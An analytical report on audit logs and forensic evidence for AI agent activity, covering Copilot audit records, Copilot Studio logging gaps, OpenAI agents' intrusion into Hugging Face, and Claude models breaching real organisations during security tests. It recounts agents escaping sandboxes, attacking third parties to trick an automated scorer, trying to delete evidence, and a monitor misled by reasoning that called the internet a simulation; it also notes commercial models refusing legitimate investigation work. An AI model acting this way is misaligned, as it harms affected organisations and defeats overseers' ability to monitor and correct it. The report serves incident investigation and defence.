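According to Microsoft, the record shows who used Copilot, when, and in which program. If a custom agent was involved, it gives the agent's ID, name and version. A field called AccessedResources lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot used to produce its answer. For each one, it can include:

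- the name, type, unique ID and location
- whether Copilot read, created or modified it, and whether this succeeded
- the sensitivity label, if the organisation had given it one
- any policy that blocked or restricted access
- whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection, which is text in the item that tries to give the AI instructions

If the fictional firm had used Copilot to prepare the renewal offer, it could have answered most of its questions from this record. The record would identify the customer file and separate Copilot's work from the account manager's, which default storage logs and mailbox entries don't reliably do.

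The record identifies the user's prompt and Copilot's reply only by ID. Microsoft keeps their text in a separate compliance record in the user's mailbox. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) examined some of these compliance records and found part of the content encoded but easy to decode. It also relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that detailed records carry a legal risk. If a record shows that Copilot consulted a file, even briefly, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file.

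Copilot's record is also closer to an agent-side log than MailItemsAccessed is, because Microsoft runs both the assistant and the log. In August 2025, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* disclosed that Copilot had sometimes used a file without the audit log showing it. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw but did not intend to tell customers about it. Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix and found the file details in the record. For interactions before the fix, an investigator cannot treat a file's absence from the record as evidence that Copilot did not use it.

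By default, Microsoft records less about other companies' agents. It creates interaction records for non-Microsoft AI applications only after the customer enables separate billing for them, and then keeps the records for 180 days. If the fictional firm had not enabled this billing, its evidence would be limited to what the outside agent did in each mailbox or file store.

Some tools for analysing agents' activity also depend on the licence. Microsoft said in a 2026 notice that its new monitoring of agents, including a service that looks for risky behaviour by insiders, requires a Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 subscription. Other customers still receive the basic Copilot records. They are in a similar position to organisations in 2023 that had MailItemsAccessed records but no alert rule like the State Department's.

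### Missing records in Copilot Studio

Investigators also need to know who changed an agent's settings, since a change can determine what the agent reads and whether anyone logs it. Customers build custom agents in a product called Copilot Studio. Microsoft's documentation stated that logging of administrative activity there was on by default for every customer. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), by the research team of a monitoring company, found that this was not true of four documented events:

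| Event | What it should record |
|---|---|
| BotAuthUpdate | A change to how users must sign in to the agent |
| BotAppInsightsUpdate | A change to the agent's detailed logging, which can include conversations |
| BotShare | Sharing the agent with other users |
| BotPublish | Publishing a new version of the agent |

In August 2025, the researchers created an agent, changed its sign-in settings, changed its logging settings, shared it and published it. They then searched the audit log. After 30 minutes it held entries for creating the agent and for some general activity, but none for the other four actions. The researchers waited 24 hours in case the entries were late, but none arrived.

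Someone with permission to edit an agent could therefore have opened it to anonymous users, turned off its conversation log and published it without leaving a record of any of these changes. Copilot's interaction records would not have covered the anonymous users' conversations either, because Microsoft creates those records only for users who have signed in. Datadog suggests checking who signed in to Copilot Studio during the affected period, which would show who could have made changes but not what they changed.

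Microsoft reproduced the problem, rated it "Important" and fixed it by 5 October 2025. Datadog confirmed that month that all four events were appearing. Datadog had also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft said it was working as intended and changed the documentation to match the log.

In November, two of the four events were missing again, those recording changes to the sign-in and logging settings. Microsoft said in December that it was preparing another fix. In January 2026, Datadog found that one of the events sometimes appeared. By March, Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the fault, while Datadog still saw the two events only occasionally or not at all. The original gap is well established, since both companies observed it. The later one is less certain and may be specific to Datadog's set-up, but an investigator should not assume from a missing event that nobody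 changed the setting.

Microsoft has since added other records of agent management. In late October 2025, it began logging when administrators deploy, update or otherwise manage Copilot agents in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, according to a Microsoft notice (2025). Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) found that in February 2026 this logging still covered only agents built in Copilot Studio.

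### Testing a documented default

A customer may not have audit records even when the vendor says the log is on by default. NVISO's clients had no audit log because the setting was off. In Copilot Studio, auditing was on, but the software did not produce the events. Checking the settings would have revealed the first problem but not the second.

CISA's playbook recommends that an administrator look up which events are active for a mailbox, then search the log to confirm that entries are arriving. A stronger test is to perform a known action, note the time, wait at least a day and look for the matching entry. For mail, the test should use the agent's own connection, because opening a message in Outlook would show that logging works for Outlook, but not how many entries the agent's harness creates or whether they carry its application ID. An administrator could also check whether the 1,000-entry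 limit still exists by deliberately exceeding it in a test mailbox.

One successful test is weak evidence when a fault is intermittent. If the software records an event with probability q, it will pass k independent tests with probability qᵏ. Software that misses half of all events has a 50% chance of passing one test but only about a 3% chance of passing five. Thirty successes in a row would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 10%, but the software could still be missing one event in twenty.

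The events that disappeared again in November had been logged correctly when Datadog tested them in October, so a customer has to repeat such tests, particularly after the vendor updates the product. Keeping the dated results outside the system under test also helps, because an investigator who finds no entry for a particular week can then check whether the log was recording test actions at the time.

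## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: what logs from several parties could and could not show

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, through systems that belonged to several organisations. Investigators could therefore compare the records each had kept, whereas a Microsoft 365 customer depends on one company for most of its records.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents off the internet. Its technical report on the incident dates their escape to 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of the production systems that run Hugging Face's public service.

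### Joining logs from two systems

Before reaching Hugging Face, the agents took control of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. They used it as a base for much of the attack. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs the agents had left there.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes what its investigators did with these logs, in a passage quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. They matched the entries to the commands that the agents had run and the code they had submitted to the sandbox. They then looked for corresponding events in Hugging Face's own logs, which came from its programming interface and from the machines that process datasets. This produced about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC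 on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, which the investigators grouped into about 6,280 clusters. An animated replay, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the actions by day:

| Date | Recovered actions | Share of total | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% | Leaving the test environment and setting up communications |
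| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% | Gathering information |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% | Spreading through Hugging Face's internal systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% | Using stolen credentials and reaching source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

The sandbox logs included commands that Hugging Face could not have seen, such as ones that failed before reaching it. But the agents had administrator rights on the sandbox, so they could have altered or deleted its logs. The evidence for an action is much stronger when it also appears in Hugging Face's platform logs, because the agents would have had to falsify both sets of logs in matching ways.

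That check works less well for the first two days. Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July. The evidence for the 4,914 actions of 9 and 10 July must therefore come mostly from the sandbox.

The total also counts only the actions that Hugging Face recovered, and the agents may have taken many more. OpenAI describes agents reaching Hugging Face by other routes, including several public web services and OpenAI's own package server, which supplies software to its test machines. The sandbox would have no log of those actions, and Hugging Face would have seen at most the request that reached it.

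Hugging Face's speed was a large advantage. It cut off the agents on 13 July, two days after they entered production, so the relevant log entries were only days old. Even a 30-day retention period would have been long enough, whereas investigators of the Claude evaluation incidents started months after the events.

### Evidence that a plain search could not read

Hugging Face had more log entries than its staff could read. Its timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes reconstructing the actions by hand as "impractical", so the company used its own AI agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), these agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The work took hours rather than the days the company would have expected.

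Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator studying an attack from someone carrying one out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

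The AI analysis mattered most for finding the secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) that the agents had exposed. The agents had compressed and encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets. The investigators found the rest once they had worked out the encoding and its key. They could decode the traffic because the agents had left the key scattered through the same logs, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026).

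A text search found only 25% of the exposed secrets that investigators eventually recovered, so revoking only those would have left the other three quarters valid. The search may have missed a larger share, because the figure excludes any secrets that the investigators failed to decode. According to ZenML, Hugging Face replaced all its tokens and credentials, even for systems that the agents had not directly accessed, so its response did not depend on finding every exposed secret.

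Some results of the AI analysis are easier to trust than others. Hugging Face can compare a decoded credential with the credentials it has issued, so it would soon notice an invented one. A judgement that some activity was a decoy would be harder to check, because it depends on what the agents were trying to do.

### How two investigations became one

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. It wrote that the model might have been a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or one the attacker had downloaded. *Who Owns This Agent?* had described this problem for affected services in general.

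OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI then gives this sequence:

1. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity connected with OpenAI's package server. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face.
2. Responders traced the activity to an account at an outside storage service, where the agents had been keeping files. The report calls the service Organization 1.
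3. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face.
4. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own incident.
5. Hugging Face also reported that the hostname of OpenAI's package server, its name on the network, had appeared in its investigation, as had the same Organization 1 account.

OpenAI's report says the matching credentials made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The match alone did not prove it, because two unrelated attackers can hold the same stolen credential, particularly if it has been public. OpenAI's agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset.

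The hostname is stronger evidence because it belonged to a server inside OpenAI's research environment, and an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use it. The storage account also strengthens the link, because each company found it separately. OpenAI could then look for the same actions in its own transcripts, which Hugging Face could not do.

Both companies had relevant records before they understood them. OpenAI investigated an alert on 27 June and traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but its on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, it found an unauthorised account on the package server. It now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. According to noze, several security systems at Hugging Face produced signals during the attack, but the alert was not given a high enough priority.

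### What the companies ruled out

Both companies published findings about what the agents had not done. Several are narrower than they sound.

The agents read an internal database behind Hugging Face's dataset service. noze summarises the company's finding as "read but never written". Dubach reports only that Hugging Face found no writes from the nodes (individual machines) it examined, which leaves open a change made from a machine that nobody examined. OpenAI counted 41 production workers, or running copies of the dataset-processing program, on which its agents had executed code, so how much the finding rules out depends on how many of those workers' machines Hugging Face checked.

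Neither version shows the limits of what the agents read. Hugging Face addressed that separately, saying that the only customer records involved were operational data about searches on the dataset server.

According to noze, Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes in its source code, although the agents had obtained the permissions needed to make them. This seems to contradict OpenAI's report that agents modified a private repository on 13 July and opened a draft pull request (a proposal to add a change to the main code). The request was later closed without being accepted, and its branch was deleted.

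The two accounts are consistent if the finding covers only changes that reached released software, as Dubach words it. Someone who reviewed the repository afterwards would see no sign of the deleted branch unless they had a log of actions taken in the repository.

Hugging Face compared its published packages and software images with their expected digests, which are fingerprints calculated from each file's contents, and found that they matched. This is better evidence than a log search because it does not depend on anyone having recorded the agents' actions. Altering a file would have changed its digest, so the agents could have hidden a change only by also altering the list of expected digests. The comparison could not show whether anyone had read or copied a file.

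The agents replaced a trusted software image (a packaged program that a machine can download and start) with one of their own in the cache of OpenAI's package server. A test machine requesting the trusted image could have received theirs instead. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but "found no evidence that another workload pulled or executed the substituted image".

This rules out a download or run that would have left an entry in the records OpenAI checked. OpenAI's account of the substitution does not name those records, so a reader can't tell whether they covered every machine. By 13 July, the agents could also make themselves administrators of the package server, so the server's download log would be weaker evidence than logs from the machines that might have started the image.

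Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. Its timeline first described their contents as solutions to the test challenges, but on 30 July the company revised it to say that the datasets' names and files suggested a connection to the challenges. OpenAI's later report describes an agent reading ten protected rows from a model evaluation dataset hosted by Hugging Face, but does not specify whether this was one of the five. If it was a sixth dataset and belonged to a customer, Hugging Face's list was incomplete.

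Hugging Face could be more specific about stored secrets. Dubach reports that the company's controls blocked 84 operations on systems holding credentials and keys, but that the agents accessed one stored object containing 136 keys.

### What flow logs can exclude

According to noze, Hugging Face's network flow logs ruled out bulk extraction from the database. A flow log entry typically records the addresses of two connected machines, the time, and the number of packets and bytes sent, but none of the content. OpenNMS (2026), which makes network monitoring software, argues that such data would have shown machines connecting to others they had no reason to contact.

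Like storage metrics, a complete flow log sets an upper limit on how much data left. The agents compressed data before sending it, so an investigator has to allow for compression when calculating that limit. If the records shrank to a fifth of their size, 3 GB of traffic could hold 15 GB of records, more than a third of a 40 GB database.

The agents sent the results of their commands back through Hugging Face's own API and through public datasets on its site. Dataset-processing machines presumably exchange data with the rest of Hugging Face constantly, so an investigator who looked only for large transfers to unfamiliar addresses would miss this traffic. Counting it makes the upper limit on the data sent out less likely to be too low, but also much higher.

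Hugging Face's finding concerned the database and does not rule out that large files left the company. OpenAI reports that one agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account, and that agents downloaded four private code repositories. A download made with an accepted token can look like ordinary customer traffic in a flow log.

#### The effect of sampling

Sampling can leave a small transfer out of a flow log, as with the request to the currency service in the fictional case. If the equipment records each packet independently with probability p, the chance that it records none of k packets is (1 − p)ᵏ. The table assumes that p is 1 in 1,000, that each packet carries 1,400 bytes, and that each of the 136 keys is 200 bytes. The sampling rate is illustrative and is not Hugging Face's.

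| Data transferred | Size | Packets | Chance of no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object with 136 keys | 27 KB | 20 | 98% |
| The contract file in the fictional case | 200 KB | 143 | 87% |
| A file of about 4 MB | 4.2 MB | 3,000 | 5% |
| A private benchmark archive that agents copied | 16 MB | About 11,400 | About 1 in 90,000 |
| The private file from a user's account | 731 MB | About 522,000 | Effectively zero |

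The 136 keys could do far more damage than the 16 MB archive, yet the sampled log would almost certainly miss them.

An investigator can also use the formula in reverse to find the smallest transfer that an empty log excludes with 95% confidence. This requires (1 − p)ᵏ ≤ 0.05, or k of at least about 3/p when p is small. That is 3,000 packets (about 4 MB) at a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, and 300 packets (about 420 KB) at 1 in 100. "No bulk extraction" therefore has a definite meaning only if the investigator knows the rate that applied to those machines on those days, because rates can differ between providers and between customers' settings.

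Small transfers become easier to detect when an agent repeats them. One 20-packet read has a 2% chance of leaving a trace, but 150 such reads, totalling 3,000 packets, have a 95% chance of leaving at least one. The investigator still has to recognise that the traffic belongs together. According to noze, the agents used more than a hundred single-use addresses at one outside service to pass messages. Grouping the traffic by the machine that sent it would have kept the total intact instead of splitting it into tiny amounts by web address.

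Two conditions can make the formula misleading. The first is ordinary traffic between the same machines, which leaves sampled packets in the log whether or not an agent took anything. The investigator then has to look for an unusual volume of traffic rather than for any traffic at all. If the log holds 100 packets at a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, the best estimate is 100,000 packets, or 140 MB. The margin of error is roughly 20% either way, so a 4 MB theft would be too small to detect.

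Some logging systems sample whole connections instead of individual packets. If a system keeps one connection in 1,000, a theft over a single connection goes unrecorded 99.9% of the time, whether it involves 20 packets or half a million. An investigator who assumed packet sampling would wrongly conclude that the log would almost certainly show any bulk copying.

### The transcripts inside OpenAI

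Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its systems, but not their reasoning or their messages to each other. OpenAI had both, and gave access to two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and published their findings on 26 August.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes two main sources of data: about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged through OpenAI's package server, although OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated from each other.

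This material showed what Hugging Face's logs could not. Hugging Face's timeline describes the attacker as a single agent, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. From outside, many agents sharing the same credentials and sandbox could look like one.

The transcripts also changed the account of why the agents attacked. Hugging Face had inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. The METR and Redwood researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the answers. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers.

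The later explanation is better supported, because the researchers could read the agents' reasoning and messages. Hugging Face had to infer a motive from the files the agents opened, and an agent looking for solutions might open the same files as one studying the scorer. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why a model acts, but hundreds of agents had also been dividing up the work of tricking the scorer.

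The two sets of evidence agree on timing. Messages between agents peaked on 11 July, the same day as 44% of the actions Hugging Face recovered. The message count comes from OpenAI's package server, while the recovered actions come from the sandbox and Hugging Face's platform, so their agreement corroborates the timing.

Wijk and colleagues state several limits on their findings:

- Their datasets did not include a small fraction of the communication and activity related to the attack. Agents had also used other, less important message boards.
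- They had so much text to analyse that they delegated most of the work to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". Their classification of messages by purpose was particularly error-prone for some categories.
- They reconstructed the timestamps, which may be slightly wrong.
- They focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or try to confirm OpenAI's report.
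- OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They say that, except where their report notes it, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

The missing activity was a larger problem at first. The researchers planned a single two-day visit. They wrote two draft reports that questioned how OpenAI had put together the data and noted that it was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied a broader set of transcripts. The researchers could find such gaps because they had messages as well as transcripts. If an agent appears in the messages but has no transcript, the transcripts must be missing something it did.

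The METR and Redwood researchers were independent of OpenAI, but they relied on transcripts and messages that were not. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were inaccurate in places, so records from outside OpenAI mattered. Hugging Face's platform logs are an independent record of the agents' activity because OpenAI does not control the systems that write them.

The published accounts are less independent than the logs behind them. Forlini reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, and OpenAI says that METR and Redwood's work informed its report. When two of these accounts agree on a detail, each company may have found it separately, or one may have told the other. The matching credentials are convincing partly because each company had found them before the two shared their findings.

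### Copies left on public services

The agents also left evidence with companies that had no part in either investigation. To move code and data, they had to store pieces of it on public websites, where some remained. For example, *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security firm HiddenLayer, is based on more than 500 items from public repositories that the agents had used.

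A much larger collection came to light in September. Eight outside investigators were studying how OpenAI agents had tried to use a product made by three of the investigators when they noticed a group of shortened links containing fragments of code in the public results of a web-scanning tool. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the investigators then scanned millions of links from the same link-shortening service and pieced together more than 80,000 payloads (scripts and other data) that the agents had stored there.

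Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched items from its own investigation and said it already had copies of them. It knew about the agents' use of link shorteners but not about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months. If it did have the copies, its original evidence covered this part of the attack well, even though it had missed a large public source. Outsiders would need Hugging Face's own collection to check this.

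The 80,000 payloads and the actions that Hugging Face recorded are counts of different things, so the difference of more than 60,000 is not the number of actions that Hugging Face missed. An agent may have stored a script and never run it, or stored the same script many times, and a single action may have used several payloads.

*Swarm traces* also reports that the agents tried to delete evidence of their work. The links survived because a link shortener normally stores links so that they keep working. Investigators can't count on finding such copies. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) examined a separate set of OpenAI agent activity using only public data. Some records had been erased or were inaccessible, and the investigation could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

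## Intrusions found months later: the Claude evaluation incidents and expired logs

Hugging Face cut off its intruders within days, while its logs were still recent. In other incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, and Anthropic discovered this only later. One of those organisations learned of the break-in at least 182 days after it happened.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its test transcripts for signs that Claude had also reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. An evaluation run is a single test session in which a model works on a task in a controlled environment while its actions are logged (Fortune, 2026). In six of the runs, Claude had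 broken into the systems of three organisations.

An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden information. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Anthropic found all three incidents by 24 July, a day after it started looking. It sent notices to the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion, although the agent-side log had recorded it.

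That full log of the runs had existed all along, but nobody had read the relevant parts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### Four incidents and their dates

A fourth incident was discovered in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed it on 9 September and gave more detail on the first three.

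| Model | Date | What it did | Days until notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Took administrator control of a machine, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information | 182 to 251 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Probably April | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account | 88 to 117 |
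| Internal research model | Probably June | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems | 27 to 56 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 18 July | Published a malicious software package, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | 9 |

Some of these dates are inferred. Anthropic wrote that the earliest of the first three incidents dated to April but didn't say which one it was. Public package records date the Mythos 5 incident to 18 July, and June 2026 appears as the current date in the research model's written reasoning. That leaves the Opus 4.7 incident as the one from April.

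The delays for these three run to 27 July, when Anthropic sent the notices, but the organisation it could not reach at first waited longer. Anthropic has not published the date it notified the party affected by the January incident. It identified the transcripts in August and had notified everyone by 9 September, so that delay could be as short as 31 January to 1 August or as long as 1 January to 9 September.

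### A package that outsiders recorded within minutes

In the Mythos 5 incident, outsiders recorded the action long before Anthropic noticed it. The model had uploaded its package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed the package.

For the newsletter *Edition 14*, Hakan (2026), a journalist who covered the incident, retrieved the package's creation time from PyPI's public changelog. It corresponds to 11:27 UTC on 18 July. The package's entry in OSV, a public database of software security problems, has a publication time of 11:43 UTC, 16 minutes later (*MAL-2026-10779*, 2026). The entry now attributes the package to Anthropic's AI agent, but the version containing that attribution appears to date from 9 September. If so, the public record showed for more than seven weeks that the package had been created but did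 not identify who created it.

The link between the two came from outside Anthropic. A member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents had guessed which package it was. Hakan checked the guess against Anthropic's July report, which said that the package had been online for about an hour and that few systems had downloaded it. Both details matched. Hakan points out that this method helps only someone who already has an idea of what to look for.

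PyPI's records are also more precise than Anthropic's account about timing. Anthropic first wrote that the package was available for roughly an hour. In September it wrote about 90 minutes, then corrected this a day later to less than an hour. The changelog shows that PyPI quarantined the package within 18 minutes. Quarantine and final removal may be separate steps, so the figures may not conflict.

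The number of affected systems is uncertain. Anthropic counted 15 systems that installed the package and ran its code, but public statistics show 19 downloads that day through pip, the standard Python installer. One system could have downloaded the package more than once, since the model published three versions. Some machines may also have downloaded it without running the code, or run the code without it reporting back to the model. Investigators would need logs from the machines to distinguish between these explanations.

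### What the first search missed

Anthropic's first review was quick partly because it used an AI agent to search the transcripts. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the evaluation organisation that had also sent staff to OpenAI. It found the January incident among those runs.

The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

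This is reassuring about the number of serious incidents, but less so than the 481 million transcripts might suggest, because rediscovering four known incidents is a small test of the method. A search that had a 50% chance of catching each serious incident, independently of the others, would still find all four about 6% of the time. The result therefore can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a search that misses half of such incidents. Anthropic also knew about all four beforehand and may have designed the search with them in mind. The conclusion doesn't cover milder incidents.

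An AI reviewer can also be misled by the reasoning of the model it reviews. Anthropic tested an existing monitoring system, separate from this search, on the incident transcripts. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%. Reasoning helps explain why a model acted, but someone searching for harmful actions should also search the transcripts with the reasoning removed.

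In the research model's incident, the monitor probably raised an alarm only because the model eventually wrote that it was causing harm. Anthropic suggests that the harm may not have been apparent from the transcript alone. The reply to a tool call does not necessarily show who owned the other system or what happened inside it afterwards.

For example, Opus 4.7 sent the real company's application a request to delete a user. Anthropic describes the account as deleted, but when researchers resumed the transcript at a later point and questioned the model, it answered only that the request had probably deleted a real record. The company could check whether the record was deleted by comparing its database with a backup.

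### How long a log has to last

A counterparty that learns of an intrusion from someone else can investigate only with the records it still has. Let R be the log's retention period and D the detection delay, both in days. An investigator needs another P days to find the right organisation and have it preserve a copy, so an entry survives only if

R > D + P

Anthropic started looking for incidents on 23 July, so D was between 84 and 113 days for the April incident. It took a day to identify the incidents and three more to send the notices. Each affected organisation then had to read the notice, work out which systems were involved and copy the logs, so P was at least four days, and longer for the organisation that Anthropic could not reach at first.

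The organisations have not disclosed how long they keep logs or which services they use. The table shows which log entries would still have existed when Anthropic notified them, based on the incident dates and the retention periods of some widely used services.

| Record | Retention period | July package | April incident | January incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail Event history | 90 days | Yes | Only if it happened on 29 or 30 April | No |
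| Microsoft 365 audit log, standard | 180 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft 365 audit log, main services under E5 | One year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Enterprise audit log | Export covers 180 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| CloudTrail trail in the customer's own bucket | Set by the customer | Depends on the setting | Depends on the setting | Depends on the setting |

When logs are kept for 90 days, a few days' delay in giving notice can mean losing entries. If the April organisation had been told on 23 July, when the review began, it could have retrieved entries from 25 April onwards. By 27 July, the earliest entries it could retrieve were from 29 April, and those were due to expire in one day.

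A 180-day log would still have held entries from April when the notices went out, with at least 63 days to spare. It would have been too short for the January incident, whatever day in January it happened. Even entries from 31 January would have expired on 30 July, the day Anthropic announced the other three incidents. If the first search had caught the January incident and Anthropic had sent that notice on 27 July too, entries from the last three days of January would still have existed. With a one-year log, the same entries would have survived whether or not the first search missed the transcripts.

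Keeping logs for only a week would not have been enough even for the July package, because the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered would have lost the entries for 18 July two days before the notice.

An organisation that checks its logs near the end of their retention period may find only part of the record, because the oldest entries are deleted first. The test runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. If an intrusion continued for several hours, the entries showing how the agent got in would disappear before those showing what it did at the end. The organisation might then know what the agent took but not which weakness to fix.

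Event history also omits reads of stored files, so even an entry from 30 April would not show which files an agent had opened. The Claude Enterprise log would not have helped the organisations in these incidents, because it covers a customer's own use of Claude. According to Anthropic, it records events such as sign-ins, file uploads and new conversations, but exports leave out chat titles and contents. Anthropic's list of events does not include individual tool calls. A customer could see from the log that an employee started a conversation on a certain day, then look for the text in a separate data export.

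#### Typical delays

Other investigations went better because the intrusions were found sooner, after two days at Hugging Face and about a month at the State Department in 2023. Logs kept for 90 days easily cover both delays.

These cases and the four Claude incidents are too few to establish a typical delay for intrusions by agents. Their average would also be too low, because undiscovered intrusions have no measured delay. A calculation made in July would have omitted the January incident, which turned out to have the longest delay of the four.

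Anthropic has since tried to detect intrusions sooner. It describes a classifier that watches a test as it runs. If the model appears to be escaping or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. If this works, Anthropic would know about an intrusion within minutes, and a counterparty that keeps logs for only a week would usually still have time to check them. The measure protects only against agents that Anthropic or its partners monitor in this way.

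### Evidence that remains after the log expires

Some of the agents' actions changed the systems they entered, and those changes can outlast any log. The research model left a remote-control script on a machine. The early Opus 4.6 altered settings to make its target easier to access. While attacking the real company, Opus 4.7 found user accounts with addresses like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created. Such an account stays in the database until someone removes it, and an administrator who found it could recognise "ctf" as the usual abbreviation for capture-the-flag.

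Reading data leaves no such traces. If the logs from the January incident have expired, the transcript may be the only evidence that the agent read one person's personal information.

The transcripts are detailed, and Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to conceal their actions. But Anthropic, which was responsible for the intrusions, also holds the transcripts and decides who can read them. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, which anyone can compare with PyPI's records. In July, it said it could not yet release the others because it had to protect the affected organisations, so the public has only Anthropic's description of the January and April incidents.

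Even a complete transcript can be misread. Anthropic originally stated in its September assessment that the research model had broken into several neighbouring systems. The next day, the company corrected this to say that the model had tried to access several but got into only one. Access logs from those systems would allow an independent check of the correction, if their owners still have them.

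Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks and can be extended. As at OpenAI, the independent investigators rely on the company's own transcripts. Anthropic's description of the agreement does not mention any logs from the affected organisations or from the networks in between.

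METR does not appear to have published findings from this investigation as of early December 2026. In October it published a separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report of August 2026, without the access promised for the investigation, so their review does not check the transcripts or what remains in the counterparties' logs.

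## Coding agents on a developer's computer: effects that never reach another party

When a coding agent works only on its developer's laptop, there is no other party to log its actions, as the organisations that Claude broke into could have done. The agent can also usually change the evidence on the disk, because it runs under the developer's own account.

The only outside record of the agent's work may be the model provider's copy of its exchange with the model, which would include any file contents the harness sent. *FALC* (2026), a model of the evidence that AI systems leave behind, places such traces on the user's device, a server or both. If the model runs on the developer's computer, there is no outside copy.

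### What the operating system records

In a fictional session, a developer asks an agent to find out why a payment page fails. The agent reads the .env file, which holds the application's passwords. It runs the project's tests with a shell command, edits one source file, deletes another and queries a test database on the laptop. Finally, it runs a build script, which starts another program as a subprocess.

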